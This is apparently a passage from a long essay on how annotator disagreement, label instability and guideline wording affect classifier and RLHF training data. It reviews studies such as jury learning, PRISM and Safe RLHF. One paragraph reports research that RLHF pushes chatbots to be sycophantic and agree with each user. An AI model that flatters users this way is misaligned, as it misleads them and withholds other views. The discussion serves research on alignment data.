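Majority labels can also be inconsistent with one another. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two sentences containing the same phrase. Most annotators of one sentence find the phrase offensive, but most annotators of the other do not. A model is then trained on opposite labels for the same phrase, even if every annotator was consistent.

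### One comment, three methods

Most methods for keeping annotators' disagreement were designed for classifiers, which sort text into categories. For example, two women label the comment "Typical woman driver, keep her away from the car park" toxic, and three men label it not toxic. A majority vote records "not toxic" and discards the two dissenting labels before training.

A soft label keeps the proportions. The classifier takes in the text and learns to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, here 40% toxic and 60% not. If p is the probability it gives to "toxic", the penalty in training is

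penalty = −0.4 × ln(p) − 0.6 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.67, when p is 0.4. A classifier that gave the comment only a 5% chance of being toxic would have a penalty of 1.23. Under the majority label, the penalty for the same prediction would be just 0.05, and training would push p further towards zero. But two people clicking at random would produce the same soft label as the two women. Gordon and colleagues object that a developer making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many.

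Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead predict a label for each annotator. In their classifier, a shared language model turns the comment into a list of numbers, and a small separate output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's likely label. The shared model learns from everyone's labels, while each output layer learns only from its own annotator's. For a new comment, the classifier predicts every annotator's label, including those of annotators who have never seen the comment.

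If the classifier has learned the five annotators' habits, it predicts two votes for "toxic" and three against. The majority label is still "not toxic", but the developer can now also measure the disagreement. The variance of the votes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the developer could send the comment to a human moderator.

This method predicted the majority label slightly better than a classifier trained on majority labels (F1 score of 59.5 versus 57.3) on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 annotators. In emotion recognition, it did better on two of six emotions with 82 annotators, some of whom had given fewer than 100 labels. It did better on four when the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by agreement, which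 could help where each person has given few labels.

Jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, also predicts each annotator's response. It takes in the text and the annotators' identities and characteristics. In addition, the developer specifies what kinds of annotators should sit on a jury. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who match this description, predicts their votes, and reports the median jury's verdict.

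Suppose the system predicts that three-quarters of the women in the data set and one-quarter of the men would call the car-park comment toxic. A jury of four women and eight men would have about 3 + 2 = 5 votes out of 12 for "toxic", so the comment would pass. A jury of eight women and four men would have about 6 + 1 = 7, so it would fail. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a verdict. Giving three of the men's seats to women would reverse the first jury's verdict.

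On the same scale from 0 to 4, jury learning predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only annotators' group membership had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ within their groups. In a separate test, online moderators designed their own juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

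The method does nothing to stop a developer from changing the jury's makeup until it gets the verdict it wants. But outsiders can read and dispute a jury list, whereas the makeup of a majority usually depends on who happened to sign up for the annotation work.

### From labels to a chatbot's answers

A classifier can estimate that 40% of people would object to a comment, but a chatbot has to answer the person who asked. Research on how it should answer is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

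An Overton-pluralistic model covers all the reasonable answers: expand widely, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer may also rule out answers on safety grounds. If the developer sets the window badly, the model can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give this range of answers directly, whereas an earlier system combined several community-specific models and needed another model to summarise their output.

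A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to produce a stereotype.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the residents want a wide expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers follow those proportions over many conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the model also repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a developer needs tight control.

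The complaint that a pluralistic chatbot would refuse the paracetamol question four times in five therefore applies only to distributional pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot could give everyone the same answer, stating the daily limit and explaining why some people would prefer that the user speak to a pharmacist. A company could require such answers in its guideline, but it would first have to decide whether stating the limit is reasonable, and the five annotators disagreed about that.

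A model that matches a population's overall views can also be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall split of 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. So a developer who claims to represent people's views has to specify which people they mean.

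Even a model that represents everyone correctly on average may tell each person what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that RLHF encourages this because people tend to reward agreement. A chatbot that agrees with every user gives answers as varied as its users' opinions, but it shows no user a view other than their own. Keeping annotators' disagreement in the data does not by itself solve this problem, and a reward model that predicts a spread of scores does not solve it either if training still rewards agreement with the user.

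### Results on disputed posts

Two studies from 2026 test how well the classifier methods work where people disagree, and neither is very encouraging. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Annotators disagreed on nearly half the posts in the training set. On 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

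The researchers see this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. That seems plausible, but the other 57.4% of disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal", so annotators disagreed even more often about whether a post was harmful at all. Posts with the majority label "offensive" were the most disputed, at 67.9%, partly because people can dispute a middle category from either side.

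Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of the same language model.

| Result on the test set | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
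| Average confidence in errors on splits between "hateful" and "offensive" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts, measured as agreement with the majority label, and separate outputs for each annotator lowered it. This is a setback for the hope that keeping the votes would make classifiers better at hard cases, but perspectivists reject the majority label as the standard. When three annotators split two to one, even one of them picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time.

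The researchers also averaged the separate outputs into one prediction, which they acknowledge can erase minority views the model had learned. They could not try jury learning because HateXplain lacks information about the annotators' backgrounds. The clearest benefit, shown in the last row, is that a classifier with separate outputs was much less confident when it was wrong. This would help a company decide which posts a person should review.

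In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of scoring against a majority by measuring how well a method predicts each annotator. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English data sets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people rated the same text differently, then compared this with the algorithms' error for that annotator.

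The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with others. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement raised the squared error by about 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4 (0.025 × 16). The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. This is surprising because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had partly attributed their weaker results to annotators with few labels.

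The methods meant to preserve dissent are least accurate for dissenters. Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable, because a person who usually agrees with others is easier to predict from their answers. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a predicted dissenting vote as a good substitute for asking the person. But the result doesn't show that dissenters would be better off under a majority vote, which makes no attempt to represent them.

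Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset makers who want accurate predictions to work on guidelines that increase agreement. Their study is correlational, and they did not test whether a better guideline would have this effect. A perspectivist would also object that following this advice makes annotators easier to predict by removing the differences the methods were meant to capture.

### When the dissenter is simply wrong

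Some annotators misread the text, misunderstand the task or click the wrong button. Keeping every label preserves these mistakes too, and a jury of careless annotators is no fairer than a majority vote among them. The votes for the US suicide hotline in OpenAI's experiment were probably mistakes of this kind.

HateXplain allows a partial test of this explanation because its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues examined posts that some annotators had labeled "hateful" and others "offensive". For each pair of annotators, they calculated overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.586 among pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 among pairs who chose the same label, and the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but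 chose different labels.

Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these splits. Some annotators may still have misunderstood the instructions, since someone with the wrong idea of what "hateful" means may highlight the right words and choose the wrong label. The researchers say that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in judgement from noise.

More annotators would help, but on a fixed budget, getting five opinions on each comparison means covering a fifth as many comparisons. A developer may reasonably prefer wider coverage for requests on which hardly anyone disagrees. Several opinions are most worth paying for on contested requests, provided the differences between people are real. Three labels from three people can't show whether they are, because any of the three might answer differently a second time.

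## The case for checking first whether labels measure a stable judgement

Suppose the developer shows the five annotators the paracetamol responses again two weeks later, in reverse order. If the dissenter chooses B again for the same reason, the developer has a stable judgement to correct or preserve. But if the dissenter now chooses A, a perspectivist who kept the first label would have preserved a choice that didn't reflect a stable judgement. The other four need the same test, because if two of them switch to B and the dissenter still chooses B, the majority label becomes B.

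Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether labels measure a stable judgement before deciding how to combine them. RLHF relies on the assumptions that each person has a preference between responses, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Perspectivists dispute the last assumption, while Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the first two. They accept that all three hold reasonably well when one response is plainly better, but they worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where annotators may never have thought about the question before.

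### Ideas from survey research

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave largely unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Annotators are in a similar position when they must score a response without a "don't know" button. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

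A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". A PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same reply, in which a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such judgements contain some information. Someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, equal to a score difference of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference, though a single label would record only that A won.

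Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. "Helpful" fails this test if one annotator takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Annotators can also use the same scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. A developer who applied one cut-off to all their scores would overestimate how much they disagreed about harm.

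Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

| Kind of label | What the label records | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what came to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A misread task or a faulty question | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
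| Genuine preference | A view the person holds, perhaps loosely | Train on it, and keep real differences between people |

Their example of an artefact is a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's message. The same annotator scored it 47 and 1.

### Conflicting scores for identical replies

To find unstable labels, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

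The 57% is a share of the conflicting cases, so it does not measure how many labels in PRISM are non-attitudes. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found more consistent scoring in a separate set of 44 duplicates, in which one person had scored identical replies. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different people scored the same reply to the same prompt, the gap averaged 35.4. In this small sample, people differed from one another far more than from themselves, which supports the perspectivists. But most of these duplicates appeared together on one screen, so they show how precisely people can position a slider rather than whether their opinions last.

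The same problem may affect the 44 conflicting cases. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on different occasions, but after the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side. Some of the conflicting scores, such as the 100 and 50 for identical replies to a user's thanks for advice, were probably given on a single screen. A rater who sees two identical replies may assume they are supposed to differ.

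For safety data, it also matters that the evidence for missing opinions comes from material on which hardly anyone needs an opinion. The researchers classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with 7 of the 8 over factual answers, but none of the 18 over subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks. The classification is also partly circular, since they called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference that anyone might have about it. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

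### The same request in different words

To study judgements of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used a data set from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people used their own values to rate 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent.

| Subject of the equivalent pair | Mean ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
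|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

On the app requests, people's judgements moved in both directions and the averages barely changed. Averaging the labels of a hundred annotators would hide this instability, but a developer who pays for one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, would train on it. On the reactor requests, the average moved by 15 points, so hiring more annotators would not have solved the problem.

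Wording alone may not have caused these differences. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If both requests in a pair came from the same original, the model had written them to differ in harm. One of the app requests specifies that the researcher will not exploit the flaws, while the other asks for detailed steps, and a careful reader could rate the second as more harmful. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

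The conflicts in the other four pairs are harder to explain away. The researcher expected one request in each pair to seem more harmful, but 7.9% of people's ratings went the other way by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

### Whether unstable annotators shift the verdict

PluriHarms did not ask anyone to rate the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an indirect measure of each person's consistency:

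inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A theme might be self-harm or privacy, and a ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average. If their labels really are unstable, the errors would push a model towards answering dangerous requests rather than cancel out.

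But the ratio can also penalise people for noticing differences in severity. Suppose two annotators rate five self-harm requests of increasing severity. The first rates all five 90, so the variance and the ratio are both 0. The second gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which has a variance of 800. If random sets of this person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.8. The second annotator looks much less consistent and, with an average of 50, more lenient, but may give the same ratings next week. This is a serious weakness because Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests with different levels of harm.

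Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small groups of annotators by repeatedly drawing five people and recording whether a majority rated each request above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But their appendix gives 17 reversals out of 150 (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The filter also removed half the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. Many of the requests were borderline, so removing a random half might have reversed some verdicts too, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

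They did not train a model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the opposite by deliberately corrupting Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on about 16% of pairs halved the average score gap in a small reward model, while halving it in a larger model took swaps on about 33%. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would probably miss the problem. With 30% swapped, swaps on the closest pairs did much more damage than swaps on clear ones. People probably waver most on close pairs, although wavering does not produce the same errors as random swaps.

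### What happens when researchers ask again

A direct retest is easier to interpret. Suppose an annotator has a settled view on most comparisons but tosses a coin on a share q of them. Half of the coin tosses will match the second time, so

agreement with oneself = 1 − q/2

An annotator who repeats 90% of their choices could therefore be guessing on 20% of them.

The few retests suggest that people are fairly stable on simple questions and less so on contested ones. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), one annotator relabelled 500 French comments for toxicity and gave the same label 97–98% of the time, although the annotator had marked nearly 10% as "maybe". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses again after a delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but they were not judging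 safety. In one experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), most people repeated more than 90% of their answers to moral scenarios. On the controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of 52 people were stable on every repeated scenario.

People's general wishes may last longer than their individual judgements. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, contacted 530 PRISM participants nearly two years later and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence of stability, because people tend to accept a view when someone tells them it is theirs. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed the rejected response as their choice. They failed to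 notice 91% of the 200 swaps. The swap came after the choice, so this does not show that they would have chosen differently a second time.

In a stricter check, PRISM-X also had participants both rate and rank four models in the same session. The two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so nearly a third of the favourites depended on how the researchers asked. None of these studies had the same people compare the same refusal and answer on two occasions, so the stability of labels like those for the paracetamol question remains largely untested.

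Using models as annotators does not avoid the problem of unstable judgements, though repeating a model's judgement costs little. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), researchers ran model judges three times on the same chatbot responses. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes six models that often gave contrasting verdicts on the same safety prompts.

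### Better statistics and more careful annotators

A statistician might object that existing methods can handle unreliable labels by estimating how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a label with no opinion behind it, but can learn from a judgement that depends on wording if the wording stays the same. This is convincing, because with one label per person, no statistical model can distinguish these two kinds of label without further assumptions. They also reply that the errors tend towards leniency, but that claim relies on the questionable inconsistency ratio.

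Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. But someone can pass an attention check and still get bored after labelling dozens of greetings. Bored annotators and annotators with no opinion produce equally useless labels, though shorter shifts would help only with boredom.

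Cost is a weaker objection. In their example, five annotators produce 10,000 labels for $5,000, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Each annotator would repeat 100 items, enough to estimate an 80% rate of self-agreement to within about 8 percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify an annotator who was guessing, but not to tell which of two fairly careful annotators was better.

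### What a retest can and cannot settle

Retests would help perspectivists tell whether an annotator's dissent is lasting or accidental. But discarding everyone who wavers would introduce a bias. People seem to waver most on controversial questions, so the remaining labels would come disproportionately from people with firm views. In PluriHarms, the annotators who passed the consistency filter rated requests as more harmful, so a model trained on their labels might refuse more often. Wavering may also reflect a better understanding of a hard case than an immediate answer does.

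People who want the developer to define harm can use retests to find instructions that annotators cannot apply reliably. But neither consistent answers nor high agreement shows that the guideline defines harm well.

A retest also cannot detect annotators who consistently interpret a word in different ways. One may take "safer" to mean "contains no dangerous information" and another "makes injury less likely", and both could repeat their choices perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups.

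Asking annotators for their reasons can also show that they don't disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their conflicting labels. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and identified differing labels that were both correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment, which annotators often recognised as valid. With the paracetamol question, the developer would need to ask both annotators what they took "safer" to mean before deciding whether to rewrite the instruction or keep both votes.

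## How far the wording of an instruction changes the labels

Suppose the developer learns that the five annotators read "safer" differently, and rewrites the instruction. This may change how often the annotators agree, which labels they give, and how a model trained on those labels behaves. These do not always change together, although people often take a change in agreement as a sign of the other two. In the paracetamol example, four annotators chose A under one guideline and four chose B under the other. The majority label reversed, but agreement was 60% both times, because six of the ten possible pairs of annotators agreed. If a clearer wording instead turned a vote of three to two for A into five to none, agreement would rise from 40% to 100% and the majority label would stay the same.

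Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of changing a request's wording. The experiments below mostly keep the content fixed and change the question instead.

### One question or two

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. An annotator can easily say that the second is more helpful and the first more harmless. An annotator who is asked only which is better overall has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

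The researchers, largely the team behind BeaverTails, took responses from their first round of training and had crowdworkers label them both ways. The last column below corrects for the 50% agreement two people would reach by guessing.

| Question | Raw agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which response is safer? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
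| Which response is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work. They approved at least 90% of what they inspected when the questions were separate and less than 80% when the questions were combined into one.

Separate questions therefore seem to help, but only modestly. BeaverTails used the same two-stage scheme, yet its annotators agreed on rankings only about as often as the *Safe RLHF* annotators did on the combined question. The two projects labelled different responses, so this doesn't undermine the comparison within either one, but it suggests that the choice of responses can affect agreement as much as the choice of question.

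Dai and colleagues went on to train models. With the separate labels, they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, which scores a harmful response above zero and a harmless one below. Training the language model then aims to raise

average reward − λ × average cost

The weight λ grows while the average cost is above a set limit and shrinks once it is below. A comparison model was trained on the combined labels with ordinary RLHF. In GPT-4's evaluations, its helpfulness improved notably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with the new method.

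This comparison changed both the labels and the training method. In a further test, the researchers kept the separate labels but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. None balanced the two aims as well as the adjustable weight. At least some of the improvement therefore came from the method, and the experiment can't show how much came from asking two questions.

### Scores and choices

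Developers usually ask annotators to choose between two responses because they believe choices are more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief on 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 annotators, who were taking a graduate computer science course, each did two tasks on the same items at different times. In one task, they scored each response from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they chose the better of two responses, or neither, and marked how much better it was. Two annotators labelled every item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

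Agreement was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. When the researchers turned each pair of scores into a choice, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40.

The labels did change. The same person's scores and choice gave the same result, including ties, only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases they favoured opposite responses, and in the other 28% one format gave a preference and the other a tie. Some of those ties probably come from the scale, since an annotator who gives both responses a 4 may still slightly prefer one.

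Annotators also tended to disagree on different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev listed the items that strongly divided annotators in each task, and the lists overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical. This makes it harder to treat a split vote as a property of the request, because the same two people may split in one format and agree in the other. But nobody repeated a task in the same format, so some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency. The study did not test how a model trained on either kind of label would behave.

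### Which harm the question names

Researchers who build data sets of harmful comments often use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as if they meant the same thing. In *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) compared definitions from 23 papers and found that they overlap heavily. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023), which gave crowdworkers and ChatGPT identically worded definitions, distinguishes the three terms. A comment is hateful if it expresses hatred of a targeted group or is meant to insult its members, offensive if it is hurtful, derogatory or obscene, and toxic if it is rude enough to make readers want to leave the discussion. Swearing about a late train may therefore be offensive, but it isn't hateful because it targets no group.

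Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, found that annotators do not use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably. The researchers examined which comments people placed under each term and how much knowing one label reveals about another. They found that features of the definitions, together with annotators' individual characteristics, explain much of the difference. They advise other researchers to choose the term that fits their purpose, and to say so when an off-the-shelf classifier detects a different concept from the one they are studying.

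Some changes of wording matter much less than others. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked people to rate how offensive a post seemed "to you", how offensive it could seem "to anyone", and how racist it was. Ratings for the first two questions correlated at 0.86, and the researchers averaged them. Ratings of offence "to you" and of racism also correlated highly overall (0.82), but much less among vulgar posts (0.32) and posts in African American English (0.41), where asking about a different harm produced quite a different ranking.

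The wording could still change the labels despite the high correlation. If everyone rated posts a point higher on the question about "anyone", the correlation would stay the same, but more posts would pass a fixed cut-off. The same people also answered the questions together, which probably made their answers more alike. I expect a similar pattern in refusal data. Replacing "dangerous" with "inappropriate" in a guideline might hardly affect labels for requests about bombs but could change many for questions about sex.

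A short definition may shift annotators' decisions without making them agree more with each other. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct shifted their own opinions partway towards it. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition did not increase agreement.

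### Whether a feature is present or a rule is broken

Guideline writers can ask annotators for a verdict, or for facts from which a formula derives the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two approaches give different answers even when the rule consists only of those facts.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. A second group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. The researchers used 2,000 images or comments for each code, and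 20 people in each group judged every item.

People who judged whether items broke the rule found fewer violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Of the four categories, the comments are the most similar to data about harmful text, so the meal figures probably overstate the difference a chatbot developer should expect.

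Part of the gap could arise because three questions give three chances for a mistaken "yes". If annotators wrongly reported each feature 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless items would count as violations. But that would not explain why the group that judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling people why they were looking for the features did not close the gap, and neither the order of the questions nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone. That is plausible, although the experiment did not measure what consequences people thought their verdicts would have.

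The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against new judgements about the rule. Those trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did after adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. On forum comments, changing the labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model with the same labels improved accuracy by 2.1%.

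This is good evidence that changing the question can affect a trained model. It does not show that the verdicts were better, because the test treated people's judgements about the rule as correct. This distinction matters for rule-based rewards and for Lyu and Rahmani's form, which also calculate a verdict from answers about features. If a developer wants the verdict that people would reach after reading the whole policy, the calculation may produce too many refusals. But if the developer has decided that certain features determine the verdict, the lenient annotators are mistaken.

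### What annotators have in mind when they read the question

Labels can shift even when the question stays the same. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people to each rate ten of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender on a five-point scale of harm. Before rating, 60 of them read a short scenario, discussed their own experience of the subject with a chatbot and reviewed a first-person summary of what they had told it. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

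The conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. It also lowered agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.111 to 0.066. Both alpha values are close to zero partly because the researchers selected posts that people with different experiences would read differently. For the same reason, they expect smaller effects on ordinary posts.

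A developer who wants everyone to apply one definition would count this as a failure, while a perspectivist could count it as a success. Both should ask whether participants simply guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about harm. Munir and colleagues' main evidence against this is the wider spread of ratings. I find that only partly convincing, because the ratings would also spread if some participants took the hint and others ignored it. The study does not test a model trained on the labels.

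### A question that needs little judgement

Annotators can agree very closely when the question requires almost no opinion about harm. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests refusals with 440 requests in 44 categories. Under its one-sentence guideline, a response counts as compliance if it has substantial content that directly resolves the request, and anything else counts as a refusal.

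Six annotators labelled the same 100 responses, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.905. About 30% of the responses in the full data set were compliant, and at that rate a kappa of 0.905 corresponds to raw agreement of about 96%. Chance-corrected agreement on the harmlessness rankings in BeaverTails was only about 0.22.

All six annotators were authors of the paper, so crowdworkers might do less well with the same sentence. The two projects also used different responses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording. Still, given a gap this large, careless reading is probably not the main reason annotators disagree about harm.

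Asking annotators only whether a response refuses or complies works partly because the researchers had already chosen the requests and classed them as potentially unsafe. One request asks for ways to lower high blood pressure quickly, and the annotator does not have to decide whether a model should answer it. With the paracetamol responses, all five annotators would presumably call A a refusal and B compliance, but the developer would still not know which to prefer.

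This definition counts nonsense as a refusal, so a model that cannot decode a request written in Morse code appears to have declined it. As a result, most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested seemed much safer when the request was in code. A third label for unintelligible responses would have distinguished refusals from failures to understand the request.

### Whether models follow a changed definition

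When models do the labelling, a developer can change the definition of harm in seconds. This saves time only if the model applies the new definition instead of the one it already learned.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts under three criteria. Under the first, a text is unsafe if it has prominent offensive or sensitive language, not counting mild, joking or quoted uses. Under the second, it is unsafe if its author has a harmful intention. Under the third, it is unsafe if the text itself contains methods or details that someone could imitate. A question about how to kill a person and get away with it is unsafe by the second criterion but safe by the third, because it contains no method, yet Llama-3.1-70B called it unsafe by both.

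The most revealing texts are those where intention and usable detail should lead to different verdicts. The table shows how often each model got both verdicts right on such texts in four collections of comments and conversations. A model that always gave the same verdict for both would score zero, and one that chose each verdict at random with equal odds would score 25%.

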